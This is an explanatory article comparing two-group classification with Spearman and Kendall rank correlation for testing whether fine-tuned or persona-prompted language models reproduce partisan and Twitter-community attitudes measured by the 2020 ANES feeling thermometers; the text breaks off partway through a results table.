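# Testing language models' political attitudes by ranking: Spearman correlation compared with two-group classification

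## How a model's political attitudes are compared with a community's

A language model is a computer program that continues text with words that are likely to come next. A model trained on one group's writing tends to express that group's likes and dislikes, and describing a member of the group in the prompt can have a similar effect. Researchers in political science and computing use this to study public opinion. They have a model write about politicians, parties and social groups in the voice of a group such as Democrats, or Twitter users who share links to the same newspapers, and then check whether the attitudes in that writing match what the real people think.

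A *community* is a group of people whose shared attitudes a researcher wants the model to reproduce. A *target* is a person, social group or institution that the community has an attitude toward. A *stance score* is a number for how favourable the community, or the model imitating it, is toward a target. The *reference data* are the survey answers or posts that researchers compare with the model's scores.

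Researchers compare a table of stance scores from the model with a matching table from people. The simplest comparison is a *two-group classification test*, which measures how often the model's output correctly identifies which of two communities is more favourable toward a target. In a harder test, the model has to rank many communities by their warmth toward one target, or many targets by one community's warmth toward them. Researchers usually grade the ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Both tests are limited because a model can get every order right and still be far off about how warm or cold anyone feels.

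### Making a model speak for a community

One method is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, on tweets by Democrats and another copy on tweets by Republicans. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "hero" in the Democratic copy, at about 10%, and "liar" in the Republican copy, at about 3%, with "joke" just behind. "Hero" was third on the Republican list, at about 2%, so a single continuation from either copy would be poor evidence of that party's attitude.

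*Reading Between the Tweets* (He, Rao and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from two communities to 20, each made up of Twitter users who shared links to similar news outlets. Other researchers have since used larger models. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama-3 for each online community, which took about three hours on four high-end processors.

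The other method leaves the model unchanged and puts a description of the speaker, called a *persona prompt*, before the question. For comparison, Jiang et al. put "As a Democrat, I think" before the phrase to be completed. He et al. needed personas for communities that lean partly toward each party, so they described an independent who agrees with Democrats a stated percentage of the time and with Republicans the rest.

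Current personas are much longer. One in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a college-educated White man in his thirties who is a liberal and a strong Democrat but rarely follows politics. It also includes his values (he cares a lot about thinking for himself and little about personal success) and the issues on which he disagrees with people who share his general politics. The paper uses a version with only demographics, party and ideology as a baseline.

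Studies disagree on how much a persona helps. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave personas to two chat models and compared more than 70,000 answers with those of real American respondents to the World Values Survey. They found no clear overall improvement, and in many cases the answers got worse, mostly on a small set of questions and for underrepresented subgroups. In *Handle with CARE* (2026), by contrast, researchers asked models to reproduce how 207 Reddit forums react to posts, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to the forums' real attitudes when the prompt included information about the community. The difference in tasks may partly explain the conflict, since the first study simulated individual survey respondents and the second simulated whole forums. A researcher who writes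 "As a Democrat" into a prompt still has to check whether the model's answers match Democrats' opinions.

Results also depend on whether the model is a *base* model, which has learned only to continue text, or a *post-trained* one, which has had further training, typically to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares three matched pairs of base and post-trained models on a Pew survey about economics. The base models were better at generating answers as a respondent would, while the post-trained models were generally better when asked directly what share of people would choose each answer. This is one case study, but it fits the older practice of completing phrases with GPT-2, a base model. He and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because it refused to give personal opinions.

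### From completed phrases to a stance score

Jiang and colleagues described a way to measure a community's attitudes numerically using a model trained on its tweets, and He and colleagues adopted it. The researchers give the model an unfinished phrase about the target, such as "Joe Biden is the", and the model completes it 1,000 times. The model picks each word at random in proportion to its learned probabilities, so the completions differ, and a view that is common in the training tweets should appear often. Jiang and colleagues kept only the first line of each completion because a longer one might praise the target in one sentence and condemn it in the next.

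A second program, a sentiment classifier built for tweets, then labels every completion as negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (1). The average of the labels is the stance score. With 500 positive, 300 neutral and 200 negative completions, the score is

(500 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.30.

A thousand completions of which 300 are positive and the rest neutral would also average 0.30, so a divided community and a mildly approving one can have the same score. Sampling noise also affects the scores. The standard error for the divided community is about 0.025, so two targets whose scores differ by only a few hundredths may swap ranks when the researcher runs the model again.

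The wording of the prompt affects whether the model's completions can be scored. Jiang and colleagues tried the bare name, then the name with "is/are", "is/are a" and "is/are the". After the bare name, the model tended to produce text like "X???", which is common on Twitter but shows no attitude to score. Adding "is the" steers the model toward a description, which usually includes a judgement. The survey that supplied the reference data uses the terms "blacks" and "whites", but on Twitter those words also appear in the names of a clothing company and of television shows, so Jiang and colleagues wrote "Black people" and "White people" in the prompts. A filter added by He and colleagues kept the longest 850 of every 1,000 completions, to remove those that broke off straight after the prompt.

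A more basic worry is that a sentence's sentiment can differ from its stance. "Joe Biden is the victim of a vicious smear" is negative in tone but friendly to Biden. To check how often this happens, He and colleagues drew ten completions for each pair of community and target and had GPT-4 judge the stance toward the target. GPT-4's labels differed from the sentiment labels in about 2% of cases. They had also read completions and found them simple, such as "Joe Biden is a joke". The check depends on that simplicity and compares one program's judgement with another's, so it is good support for using sentiment to measure stance in short completions from GPT-2, but little support for doing so in the more elaborate prose of newer models.

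The classifier has to take whole sentences into account, because a sentence can be positive without containing a positive word. Jiang and colleagues also tried VADER, which scores text from a word list, and noticed that it could not recognise a sentence such as "big business is the future" as positive.

Models can also be given multiple-choice questions instead of phrases to complete. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) fine-tuned models to Reddit communities and then gave them questions to answer with A, B, C or D. In the work on latent-predisposition personas, the model replies with the number of the option it chooses. These replies are in the same units as survey answers. A stance score from averaged sentiment is on a scale from -1 to 1 that no survey respondent used, which is one reason researchers who use such scores have relied on comparing rankings.

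### The survey that supplies the human side

Jiang and colleagues and He and colleagues both took their reference data from the *2020 Exploratory Testing Survey* (2020) by the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic programme that surveys American voters. The survey collected answers online from 3,080 adult citizens between 10 and 18 April 2020. Both teams used only tweets from before 10 April, so that their fine-tuned models could not learn from anything people wrote after the survey began.

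Thirty of its questions use a *feeling thermometer*, on which respondents rate a target from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). ANES (2020) told them in the questionnaire that ratings above 50 mean they feel favourable and warm toward the person or group, ratings below 50 mean they don't, and 50 means they feel neither particularly warm nor cold. Weisberg and Miller, in *The Feeling Thermometer*, date the device's use for possible presidential candidates to 1968. They describe a card that interviewers showed to respondents, with labels at nine points of the scale, including "fairly warm or favorable feeling" at 70 degrees.

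Sixteen of the 30 targets are people. Seven of them had run for the Democratic presidential nomination that season (Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Amy Klobuchar, Kamala Harris, Andrew Yang and Pete Buttigieg). The other nine are Donald Trump, his vice president Mike Pence, Barack Obama, Nikki Haley, three members of Congress (Nancy Pelosi, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Marco Rubio), the Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas and the government scientist Anthony Fauci. The remaining 14 targets are groups and institutions: Black, White, Hispanic and Asian people, illegal immigrants (the survey's term), feminists, the #MeToo movement, transgender people, socialists, capitalists, big business, labor unions and the two major parties. Respondents could leave the box empty for anyone they did not recognise, so the average for a less famous politician comes from people who knew the name,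 and they may well follow politics more closely than the rest.

ANES designed this survey primarily to test questions for its main 2020 study, not to describe the public. The respondents came from three commercial panels that people choose to join, and there are no weights to correct for who joined. ANES cautions against using the survey to draw conclusions about the distribution of opinion in the American electorate. These limits probably do little harm to a comparison of Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of Trump, which are 60 degrees apart. They are a bigger problem for the ratings of Asian people, which averaged 68.95 among Democrats and 63.44 among Republicans, because a somewhat different mix of volunteers could change a gap that small quite a bit.

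### One table, three questions

Jiang and colleagues sorted the respondents by the party they reported and averaged each party's ratings of each target. The result is a table with communities as rows and targets as columns. Five of its 30 columns look like this:

| Community | Obama | Black people | Biden | Big business | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 81.29 | 76.22 | 66.50 | 43.14 | 17.66 |
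| Republicans | 29.99 | 66.51 | 24.40 | 57.85 | 77.83 |

The model produces a second table of the same shape, with the average sentiment in each cell. A researcher can ask three questions about the two tables.

The two-group classification test checks whether the model's table correctly shows which of two rows is higher in each column. In the columns above, the right answers are Democrats for Obama, Black people and Biden, and Republicans for big business and Trump. The score is the share of columns that the table gets right, or F1, a related measure that researchers often prefer when one answer is much more common than the other. Each column counts as one item regardless of the size of the gap, even though the parties differ by about 10 degrees over Black people and by 60 over Trump.

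*Community ranking* orders the communities within a column, where the target stays fixed. With only two communities, there is one pair to order, so the task is the same as the classification test. With the 20 communities that He and colleagues studied, each column contains 190 pairs.

What is the order along a row? Now the community stays fixed and the targets compete, which makes it a *target ranking*. Democrats put Obama first, then Black people, Biden, big business and Trump. The Republican order is Trump, Black people, big business, Obama, Biden. A row with all 30 targets contains 435 pairs, and many of them are comparisons that few people ever make explicitly, such as whether Democrats feel warmer toward labor unions or toward Elizabeth Warren. (Labor unions, by less than one degree.)

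### Putting a number on an order

To compare two orders, replace every score by its rank and work with the ranks alone. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman rho metric* traces the measure to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904 and defines it as the ordinary Pearson correlation, computed on ranks instead of the original values. Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. When there are no ties, the definition reduces to

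ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items, d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

Kendall's tau starts from pairs. Take any two items. If both lists put them in the same order the pair is *concordant*, and if the lists disagree it is *discordant*. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* gives the formula as

τ = (c − d) / (n(n − 1)/2),

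in which c and d are now the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and the denominator is the number of pairs in all. Tau therefore has a direct reading that rho lacks: it is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

For example, a model meant to represent Democrats might rank Biden first but otherwise keep the order of the Democrats' ratings in the table. The model's scores below are invented for illustration and are already on the thermometer's scale.

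| Target | Democrats' rating | Rank | Model's score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 81.29 | 1 | 70 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Black people | 76.22 | 2 | 61 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Biden | 66.50 | 3 | 78 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Big business | 43.14 | 4 | 35 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Trump | 17.66 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. For tau, five targets make ten pairs. The model orders two of them wrong, Biden over Obama and Biden over Black people, and the other eight right, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

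The two measures can give different results. Suppose a different model swaps Obama with Black people and, separately, Biden with big business. It also has two pairs in the wrong order, so its tau is again 0.6. But no target has moved by more than one place, so the squared differences add up to only 4 and rho rises to 0.8. Because rho squares the differences, one target far out of place lowers it more than several that are slightly off.

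Both measures can also be negative. If a model meant to represent Democrats ranked these five targets in the Republican order, its rho would be -0.5 and its tau -0.4. Neither value is -1 because the parties order some pairs the same way. For example, both parties rate Black people above big business.

Tied scores each take the average of the ranks they occupy, so if the model gave Obama and Biden the same top score, each would have rank 1.5. According to MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient*, the coefficient is still defined as the Pearson correlation of the ranks, but the shortcut formula no longer gives it exactly. In this case, the shortcut gives 0.825 and the definition gives 0.821.

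Adding 20 points to every one of the model's scores gives Biden 98, Obama 90, Black people 81, big business 55 and Trump 32. The ranks are the same as before, so rho is still 0.7 and tau still 0.6, even though the scores now describe Democrats who feel slightly positive about big business. Squaring the original scores gives Biden 6,084 and Trump 144, which make no sense as temperatures, but rho and tau are again unchanged. Any strictly increasing transformation, one that always turns a larger number into a larger number, leaves both correlations the same. Pearson correlation on the scores themselves is also unaffected by adding a constant, but squaring lowers it in this example from 0.93 to 0.86.

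Squaring the scores preserves their ranking only because all five are positive. On the sentiment scale, the same model would have scores of 0.56 for Biden and -0.76 for Trump, and squaring those would move Trump to the top of the ranking.

Because Spearman correlation uses only rank order, a researcher can compare averaged sentiment, which runs from -1 to 1, with thermometer ratings from 0 to 100 without converting one scale to the other. If one community's model gives more negative ratings across the board, its ranking of targets stays the same, but comparisons between communities may change. Jiang and colleagues found that their Republican model's ratings were more negative overall than their Democratic model's. In the ANES averages, Republicans rate White people 77.16 and Democrats rate them 71.25. If every Republican rating were ten degrees lower, the Republican ranking of targets would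 stay the same, but Democrats would become the party more favourable to White people. Of the 30 labels showing which party rates a target higher, this is the only one that would change.

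## The case for asking which of two groups favours a target

A reader can check the result of a two-group classification test without using statistics. For labor unions, for example, the reader checks whether the model's table puts Democrats above Republicans. A score of 28 out of 30 means that the model ranked the wrong group higher for two targets, and the reader can look at those two in the table.

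Also, the test requires only the sign of the difference between the two groups' scores. Nobody knows what average sentiment corresponds to 70 degrees on a feeling thermometer, but on either scale the sign shows which party is warmer toward Biden.

Comparing two groups on the same target also removes some errors in the scores. Suppose the sentiment classifier tends to score sentences containing "illegal immigrants" as negative because of the word "illegal", which lowers the score by 0.3 in both communities. The difference between the two scores is still correct, because both are too low by the same amount. Comparing the scores for illegal immigrants and labor unions within one community would not remove the error, since it affects only one of the two targets.

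Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, found a shared error of roughly this kind. They asked seven models how much emphasis parties in Japan and South Korea put on various policy issues, and checked the answers against the Manifesto Project, whose coders record what percentage of each party's election manifesto deals with each issue. When the models had to name which of four parties emphasised an issue most, they were right 58.1% of the time, against 22.2% for always naming the same party. When they had to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, against 37.9% for always giving the lowest level. The main problem was that the models chose levels that were too high. They called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, but the manifestos supported this in 33.7%. Yet ranking the parties by these inflated levels worked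 about as well as asking for a comparison directly (52.8% against 60.0%, on only 36 cases). Emphasis in a manifesto isn't warmth toward a target, but the result suggests that comparisons can remain informative when a shared error makes the levels unreliable.

The error cancels only if it is about equal in both communities. A bias in just one, such as the Republican model's general negativity, pushes every answer toward "Democrats".

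### Building a test from two parties' tweets

Jiang and colleagues used the two-group test to evaluate their partisan copies of GPT-2. They needed tweets by committed members of each party, but Twitter accounts don't record a party, so they inferred it from the politicians each user followed. They started with 1,074,650 active American users and a list of 930 politicians' accounts. They classified users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones.

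The thresholds are uneven because Democrats outnumbered Republicans on Twitter by about 2.65 to 1, according to Pew Research Center surveys. The rule classified 182,788 people as Democrats and 72,186 as Republicans, or 2.53 to 1. It used the accounts people followed in February 2022, almost two years after the last of the tweets, so anyone who changed sides in between is in the wrong group.

After dropping very short tweets, the team had 7,554,409 from Democrats and 4,759,441 from Republicans. They randomly sampled the Democratic tweets to match the Republican total, so that neither model would have more text to learn from. They then fine-tuned one copy of the smallest GPT-2 on each set and, for comparison, trained another pair from scratch. For each target, the test's answer was the party whose model had the higher stance score.

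The answer key came from the parties' average thermometer ratings. Democrats were warmer toward 21 of the targets and Republicans toward nine: Donald Trump, Mike Pence, Marco Rubio, Nikki Haley, Clarence Thomas, White people, capitalists, big business and the Republican Party.

Because Democrats are the correct answer for 70% of the targets, a rule that always answers "Democrats" has 70% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues therefore preferred weighted F1 to accuracy. The F1 for a label combines the share of answers with that label that are correct and the share of targets that should have the label and get it. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two labels in proportion to how common each label is. Always answering "Democrats" gets a weighted F1 of only about 58%, because it misses every target that Republicans favour. The better methods score nearly the same on both measures, so accuracy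 is enough to compare them.

### A lead of about one target

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Targets right, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is/are the" | 97.33 | 29.2 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is/are" | 96.00 | 28.8 |
| Keyword retrieval, surnames | 93.33 | 28 |
| GPT-3 Curie, best prompt | 93.33 | 28 |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch, best prompt | 90.67 | 27.2 |
| Keyword retrieval, full names | 86.67 | 26 |
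| GPT-2 without fine-tuning, best prompt | 77.33 | 23.2 |
| Always "Democrats" | 70.00 | 21 |
| Word frequency | 53.33 | 16 |

Keyword retrieval runs the sentiment classifier on real tweets that mention a target, without using a language model, and picks the party with the higher average sentiment. The word-frequency method picks the party that mentions the target more often, and it does worse than always answering "Democrats". GPT-3 Curie, a larger OpenAI model, was given a persona prompt instead of being fine-tuned.

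The fractions are averages over five runs. Jiang and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.49 points for the best method. With 30 targets, that average and standard deviation are possible only if four runs got 29 right and one got all 30. The best method therefore leads both keyword retrieval and Curie by an average of 1.2 targets.

The fine-tuned model usually misclassified only White people, while surname retrieval misclassified illegal immigrants and big business. In a typical run, then, the two methods disagreed on three targets, and the model was right on two of them. This is weak evidence that the model is better, because three targets cannot split more evenly than two to one.

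The choice of prompt changes the fine-tuned model's accuracy by more than the size of its lead. Its accuracy ranges from 84.67% to 97.33% across the four wordings, a difference of almost four targets. Jiang and colleagues compared the wordings on the same 30 targets that they used for the final score. Curie's result also depends on the wording. It got 28 targets right with "X is/are" and 25 with each of the others. Replacing the sentiment classifier with VADER, a word-list method, lowers the best fine-tuned result to 93.33%, the same as surname retrieval.

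The fine-tuned model's lead over Curie looks much larger in *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*, where EBanks and Jain (2026) propose training such models on particular states or congressional districts to map partisan attitudes. They compare the fine-tuned model's weighted F1 of 97.29% with Curie's 84.02%, but that is Curie's score with the wording that worked best for GPT-2. With its own best wording, Curie scored 93.50%, which reduces the gap from 13 points to under four.

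The evidence for separating the two parties' tweets is far stronger. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a single GPT-2 on all the tweets together and used personas to make it speak for each party. Its accuracy was between 38.00% and 53.33% depending on the wording, well below the accuracy of always answering "Democrats". It trailed the separately trained models by more than 40 points, a difference too large to depend on one or two targets. They suspect that mixing the tweets cancelled out the opposing sentiments that the model was supposed to learn.

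### Errors on small gaps and large ones

The language models err mostly on targets that the two parties rate similarly. The fine-tuned model chose the wrong party for White people, whom the parties rate 5.9 degrees apart on average. Curie chose the wrong party for Asian people (5.5 degrees) and Anthony Fauci (8.4). These are three of the four smallest gaps in the survey, where the answer key is also least certain.

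The rest of the test is easier. Eighteen of the 30 gaps are wider than 25 degrees, and knowing a politician's party is enough to answer correctly for most of the 16 people on the list.

The wrong answer on White people is also consistent with a Republican model that is too negative about every target, since such a bias would flip that answer first. An equally strong negative bias in the Democratic model would be easier to spot, because Democrats favour the target more than Republicans do in four of the five smallest gaps.

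Surname retrieval made worse mistakes. It got the direction wrong on big business, where the parties' average ratings differ by 14.7 degrees, and on illegal immigrants, where they differ by almost 30 (Democrats gave an average of 56 and Republicans 26). Retrieval and Curie both score 28 out of 30, but the gaps retrieval got backwards add up to about 45 degrees, while those Curie got backwards add up to about 14.

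One possible reason for the worse miss is that the two parties use the phrase so differently. The search term, the singular "illegal immigrant", appeared 2,815 times in the Republican tweets and 312 times in the Democratic ones. Democrats who use it may often be complaining about how other people treat immigrants, and a classifier would label those complaints negative.

Another problem with searching for real tweets is that few mention some targets. The phrase "Hispanic people" appeared 28 times in the Democratic tweets and 21 times in the Republican ones, out of 4.76 million each. A fine-tuned model can still generate 1,000 completions about Hispanic people, and it can draw on what it learned from tweets that say "Hispanic" or "Hispanics". This is a better argument for using a model than the 1.2-target lead. However, fluent completions about a rarely mentioned target may reflect GPT-2's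 original training more than the community's tweets.

### Forecasting which side would favour a policy

Direction tests have a more interesting use than recovering well-known party differences. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, used one to test whether the American split over COVID-19 could have been predicted from earlier politics. They used GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019 and so contained nothing about the pandemic.

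Each prompt began with a persona, either a strong conservative who had voted for Donald Trump or a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton. A sentence about the new virus followed, then one of 49 issues, such as whether masks in public should be mandatory. Many prompts ended with words like "I believe this is a", which the model completed. The study used 179 wordings with each persona and generated 500 completions per prompt, or 179,000 in total. A program measured whether each completion was closer in meaning to phrases such as "good idea" or "bad idea". Kozlowski and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the gap between the personas was in the same direction as the gap in surveys of real people.

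The model got the direction right in 84% of cases, far above chance. On 37 validation questions about older issues such as abortion and gun control, most wordings gave the right direction for 35.

Here the sign alone is informative, because it could easily have been the opposite. Kozlowski and colleagues cite research that links conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, which suggests that conservatives would want the stricter measures. Republicans had also worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. A comparison of sizes would have been hard to interpret, because similarity to "good idea" has no natural counterpart in survey percentages.

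Some of the errors show the limits of comparing two personas. The conservative persona was more favourable to requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars, and more likely to call the virus dangerous, both contrary to what happened. The liberal persona was more favourable both to keeping schools open and to closing them. Perhaps it was more positive about whatever the prompt proposed, which would be another bias attached to a community. This pattern was visible only because the prompts covered both a policy and its opposite.

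### Inferring a person's party from posts

Related work uses a text to predict which of the two groups its author belongs to. This is also a choice between two labels, though it doesn't test attitudes toward a target. It shows how much information about party ordinary writing contains.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8B could infer users' politics from their posts. The posts came from 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whom the researchers labelled by their activity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The researchers left out comments from those two forums so that the models couldn't rely on recognising where a comment came from. In both sets the parties are almost equal in number, so guessing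 gives an F1 of about 0.5.

From a single text, GPT-4o reached modest F1 scores of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. The model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and combining only its most confident answers for each user worked much better. On Reddit, this raised the F1 for posts outside politics from 0.606 to 0.799, close to the 0.829 from political posts. Debates about religion also revealed a good deal about users' politics (an F1 of 0.742 on Debate.org), while posts about sport, music and fashion revealed less.

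Party is even easier to detect in politicians' own writing. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a simple classifier that detects party from a Llama model's internal activations as the model processes a tweet. With 190,491 tweets by members of Congress as examples, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.935, which means that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic tweet 93.5% of the time. A model that carries such a clear signal of party has much of what it needs to tell two parties apart, but this result doesn't show whether it also represents how warmly Democrats feel toward labor unions.

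### A perfect score with almost no attitudes

A model could predict that Democrats give 60 to each of the 21 targets they favour more than Republicans do and 40 to the other nine, and that Republicans give 50 to every target. It would get all 30 answers right. But its predictions would mean that Republicans feel the same about Donald Trump, whom they actually rated 78, as about Nancy Pelosi, whom they rated 16. They would also mean that the parties are exactly as far apart over Asian people as over Trump.

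The test therefore leaves out the size of every gap, the order of targets within a party, and anyone who belongs to neither group. Jiang and colleagues did not assign a party to about 820,000 of their 1.07 million users, because those people followed politicians from both sides or too few from either. Lee and colleagues studied only people who had declared a party or made their side fairly obvious. A model could do well in both studies without providing useful information about independents, or about the difference between moderate and committed Democrats.

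Jiang and colleagues also ranked the 16 public figures by each model's stance scores. Republican politicians ranked low on the Democratic list and Democratic politicians low on the Republican one, though Andrew Yang, oddly, ranked high on both. They charted the two lists but didn't score them against the survey, although the paper's appendix contains the average ratings needed to do so.

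## The case for ranking communities and targets

Jiang and colleagues could not assign a party to about three quarters of their users. The study by He and colleagues focuses on communities that party labels fit badly. People on Twitter gather around news sources, places and interests as well as parties, so most communities contain both liberals and conservatives, and communities retweet one another. "Republican" is a poor description of a community if a third of its tweets come from liberals, and a test with only two labels cannot show whether a model has captured that community's attitudes.

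He and colleagues therefore looked for communities first and worked out their politics afterwards. They then scored the models on community ranking and target ranking, tasks they call "much more challenging" than deciding which of two communities favours a target more.

### Finding communities through shared news

The tweets came from a public collection about the 2020 American presidential election. Other researchers had gathered it by tracking the candidates' accounts and mentions of them. He et al. kept tweets posted in the United States before the ANES survey, by users who had more than 100 followers and had linked to at least one news article. That left 41 million tweets by 135,000 users, with links to 996 news outlets.

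The researchers built a network that connected each user to every outlet the user had shared, with a stronger connection for more shares. They then ran the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups whose members are more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network, and puts every user in exactly one group. The algorithm found 42 communities, and the researchers used the 20 largest, whose members wrote more than 99% of the tweets.

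Politics played no part in the grouping. A separate classifier labelled users as liberal or conservative from the text and links in their tweets, and found 89,000 liberals and 45,000 conservatives. The fraction of a community's tweets that come from liberals is its *liberal share*. Seven of the 20 communities show the range:

| Community | Users | Tweets | Liberal share | Outlets shared often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
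| 1 | 38,900 | 19.3 million | 5% | Fox News, Breitbart |
| 2 | 19,400 | 3.9 million | 90% | New York Times, Washington Post |
| 6 | 7,500 | 1.5 million | 77% | NPR, Forbes |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.7 million | 30% | CNBC, Kansas City Star |
| 14 | 1,200 | 0.3 million | 49% | Axios, WarRoom.org |
| 18 | 1,000 | 0.2 million | 48% | Reason, Detroit News |
| 19 | 800 | 0.2 million | 96% | CityLab, TheStreet |

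Eight of the 20 communities are politically mixed, with a liberal share between 30% and 66%, but together they wrote only about 2.5 million tweets, or 6% of the total. The other 12 have a liberal share of either 5% or at least 77%, and community 1 alone wrote almost half of all the tweets. A two-party description would therefore fit most of the tweets fairly well. The argument against it is strongest for the eight mixed communities, where the models had the least text to learn from.

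The liberal share also depends on a two-way label, because the classifier treats each user as wholly liberal or wholly conservative. A community of moderates and a community split evenly between committed partisans could both score near 50%. He and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

### One GPT-2 per community, with borrowed tweets

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each community, with ten passes through that community's tweets. In a second version, they exchanged tweets between communities partway through fine-tuning. They call this *message passing*, a term from graph neural networks, which update each point in a network with information from its neighbours.

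The idea is that a community that often retweets another probably shares some of its views, because a plain retweet usually signals agreement. About 80% of the tweets in the dataset are retweets or quote tweets. The researchers counted how often each community retweeted its own members and every other community, and turned the counts into fractions that add up to 1. After the fifth pass, they replaced each community's training tweets with a set of the same size, drawn from all the communities it retweets in proportion to those fractions. They kept the receiving community's own liberal share in every draw.

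The paper gives an example with 100 tweets, 70 from liberals and 30 from conservatives. Half of this community's retweets are of its own members, 40% are of a second community and 10% are of a third. Its new training set looks like this:

| Drawn from | Liberal tweets | Conservative tweets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community itself | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Second community | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Third community | 7 | 3 | 10 |
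| New training set | 70 | 30 | 100 |

In general, if community i has nᵢ tweets and a liberal share of rᵢ, and a fraction wᵢⱼ of its retweets are of community j, then it takes

wᵢⱼ · rᵢ · nᵢ liberal tweets and wᵢⱼ · (1 − rᵢ) · nᵢ conservative tweets

from community j. The split stays at 70 to 30 even if the second community is overwhelmingly liberal, because the 12 conservative tweets then come from that community's small conservative minority. Without this rule, borrowing from a more liberal neighbour would make the borrower more liberal too.

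Communities whose members mostly retweet each other borrow few tweets from other communities. Community 1, the large conservative one, is the clearest example, while communities 2 and 3 retweet outsiders more. The researchers also tried exchanging tweets more often, which would let a community receive tweets from its neighbours' neighbours, but saw no real improvement.

### A reference score for communities nobody surveyed

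ANES asked individuals for their ratings and knew nothing of these 20 communities. He and colleagues therefore calculated what each community would say from the average ratings by liberal and conservative respondents:

sᵢⱼ = rᵢ · libⱼ + (1 − rᵢ) · conⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the reference score of community i for target j, and libⱼ and conⱼ are the two average ratings of that target. With the Democratic and Republican averages for Joe Biden, 66.50 and 24.40, as stand-ins, community 6 would rate Biden at

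0.77 × 66.50 + 0.23 × 24.40 = 56.8 degrees,

and community 10, with a liberal share of 30%, at 37.0. The formula knows nothing about a community except its liberal share, so any two communities with the same share get the same scores.

The stance scores on the model's side come from completed phrases, as in Jiang and colleagues' work. For community ranking, the researchers took one target at a time, calculated Spearman's correlation between the model's 20 scores and the 20 reference scores, and averaged over the targets:

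community ranking score = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₃₀) / 30.

For target ranking, they correlated each community's 30 model scores with its 30 reference scores, then averaged the correlations over the ten largest communities, since the smaller ones had too few tweets to learn from. They also reported Kendall's tau for both tasks.

### Why compare the order and leave the levels alone

Comparing a model's sentiment scores directly with survey ratings requires converting one scale to the other. Suppose the model gives Biden an average sentiment of 0.10 in community 6, where the reference score is 56.8 degrees. If -1 converts to 0 degrees, 0 to 50 and 1 to 100, the model's score becomes 55 degrees, close to the reference. This conversion assumes that a neutral sentence about Biden corresponds to a lukewarm feeling about him. But people who feel lukewarm about a politician may seldom tweet about one, and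 those who do tweet are often angry. If so, average sentiment would be lower than the community's real warmth, and the difference between the scores would partly reflect the difference between tweeting and filling in a survey.

Comparing rankings requires no conversion between the two numbers. A researcher could estimate a better conversion from targets for which both numbers are known, but that would use up some of the survey answers meant for the test. The estimate might also have to be repeated for each community, because some communities write more angrily than others.

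He and colleagues give no explicit reason for using rank correlations, but Yeste, Greco and colleagues do in a more recent study, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026). They measured how a politician's name changes a model's support for a message on a scale from -1 to 1, while their survey ratings of the same politicians ran from 1 to 10. Because the scales differ, they compared only the order of the politicians and the direction of each difference.

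A change of units doesn't affect Pearson correlation either, so Spearman has an advantage only when the relation between the two measures is curved. Average sentiment, for example, cannot fall below -1. Once 95% of the completions about a target are negative, the score has almost no room left to drop, although a feeling thermometer could still separate a target at 5 degrees from one at 25. This compression lowers the Pearson correlation even when both measures rank the targets in the same order, while Spearman depends only on the order.

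*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), which compares people's and models' ratings of attributes such as formality and carefulness, gives the same reason for choosing Spearman. Pearson correlations would have led to the same overall conclusions there. Both measures ignore levels, which may matter more in practice than the choice between them.

### Results for ordering 20 communities

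The study prints its correlations as percentages. Here they are on the usual scale from -1 to 1, with the four wordings of the prompt that Jiang and colleagues introduced:

| Prompt | GPT-3, untuned | GPT-2, untuned | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.398 | 0.467 |
| "X is/are" | -0.031 | 0.091 | 0.418 | 0.487 |
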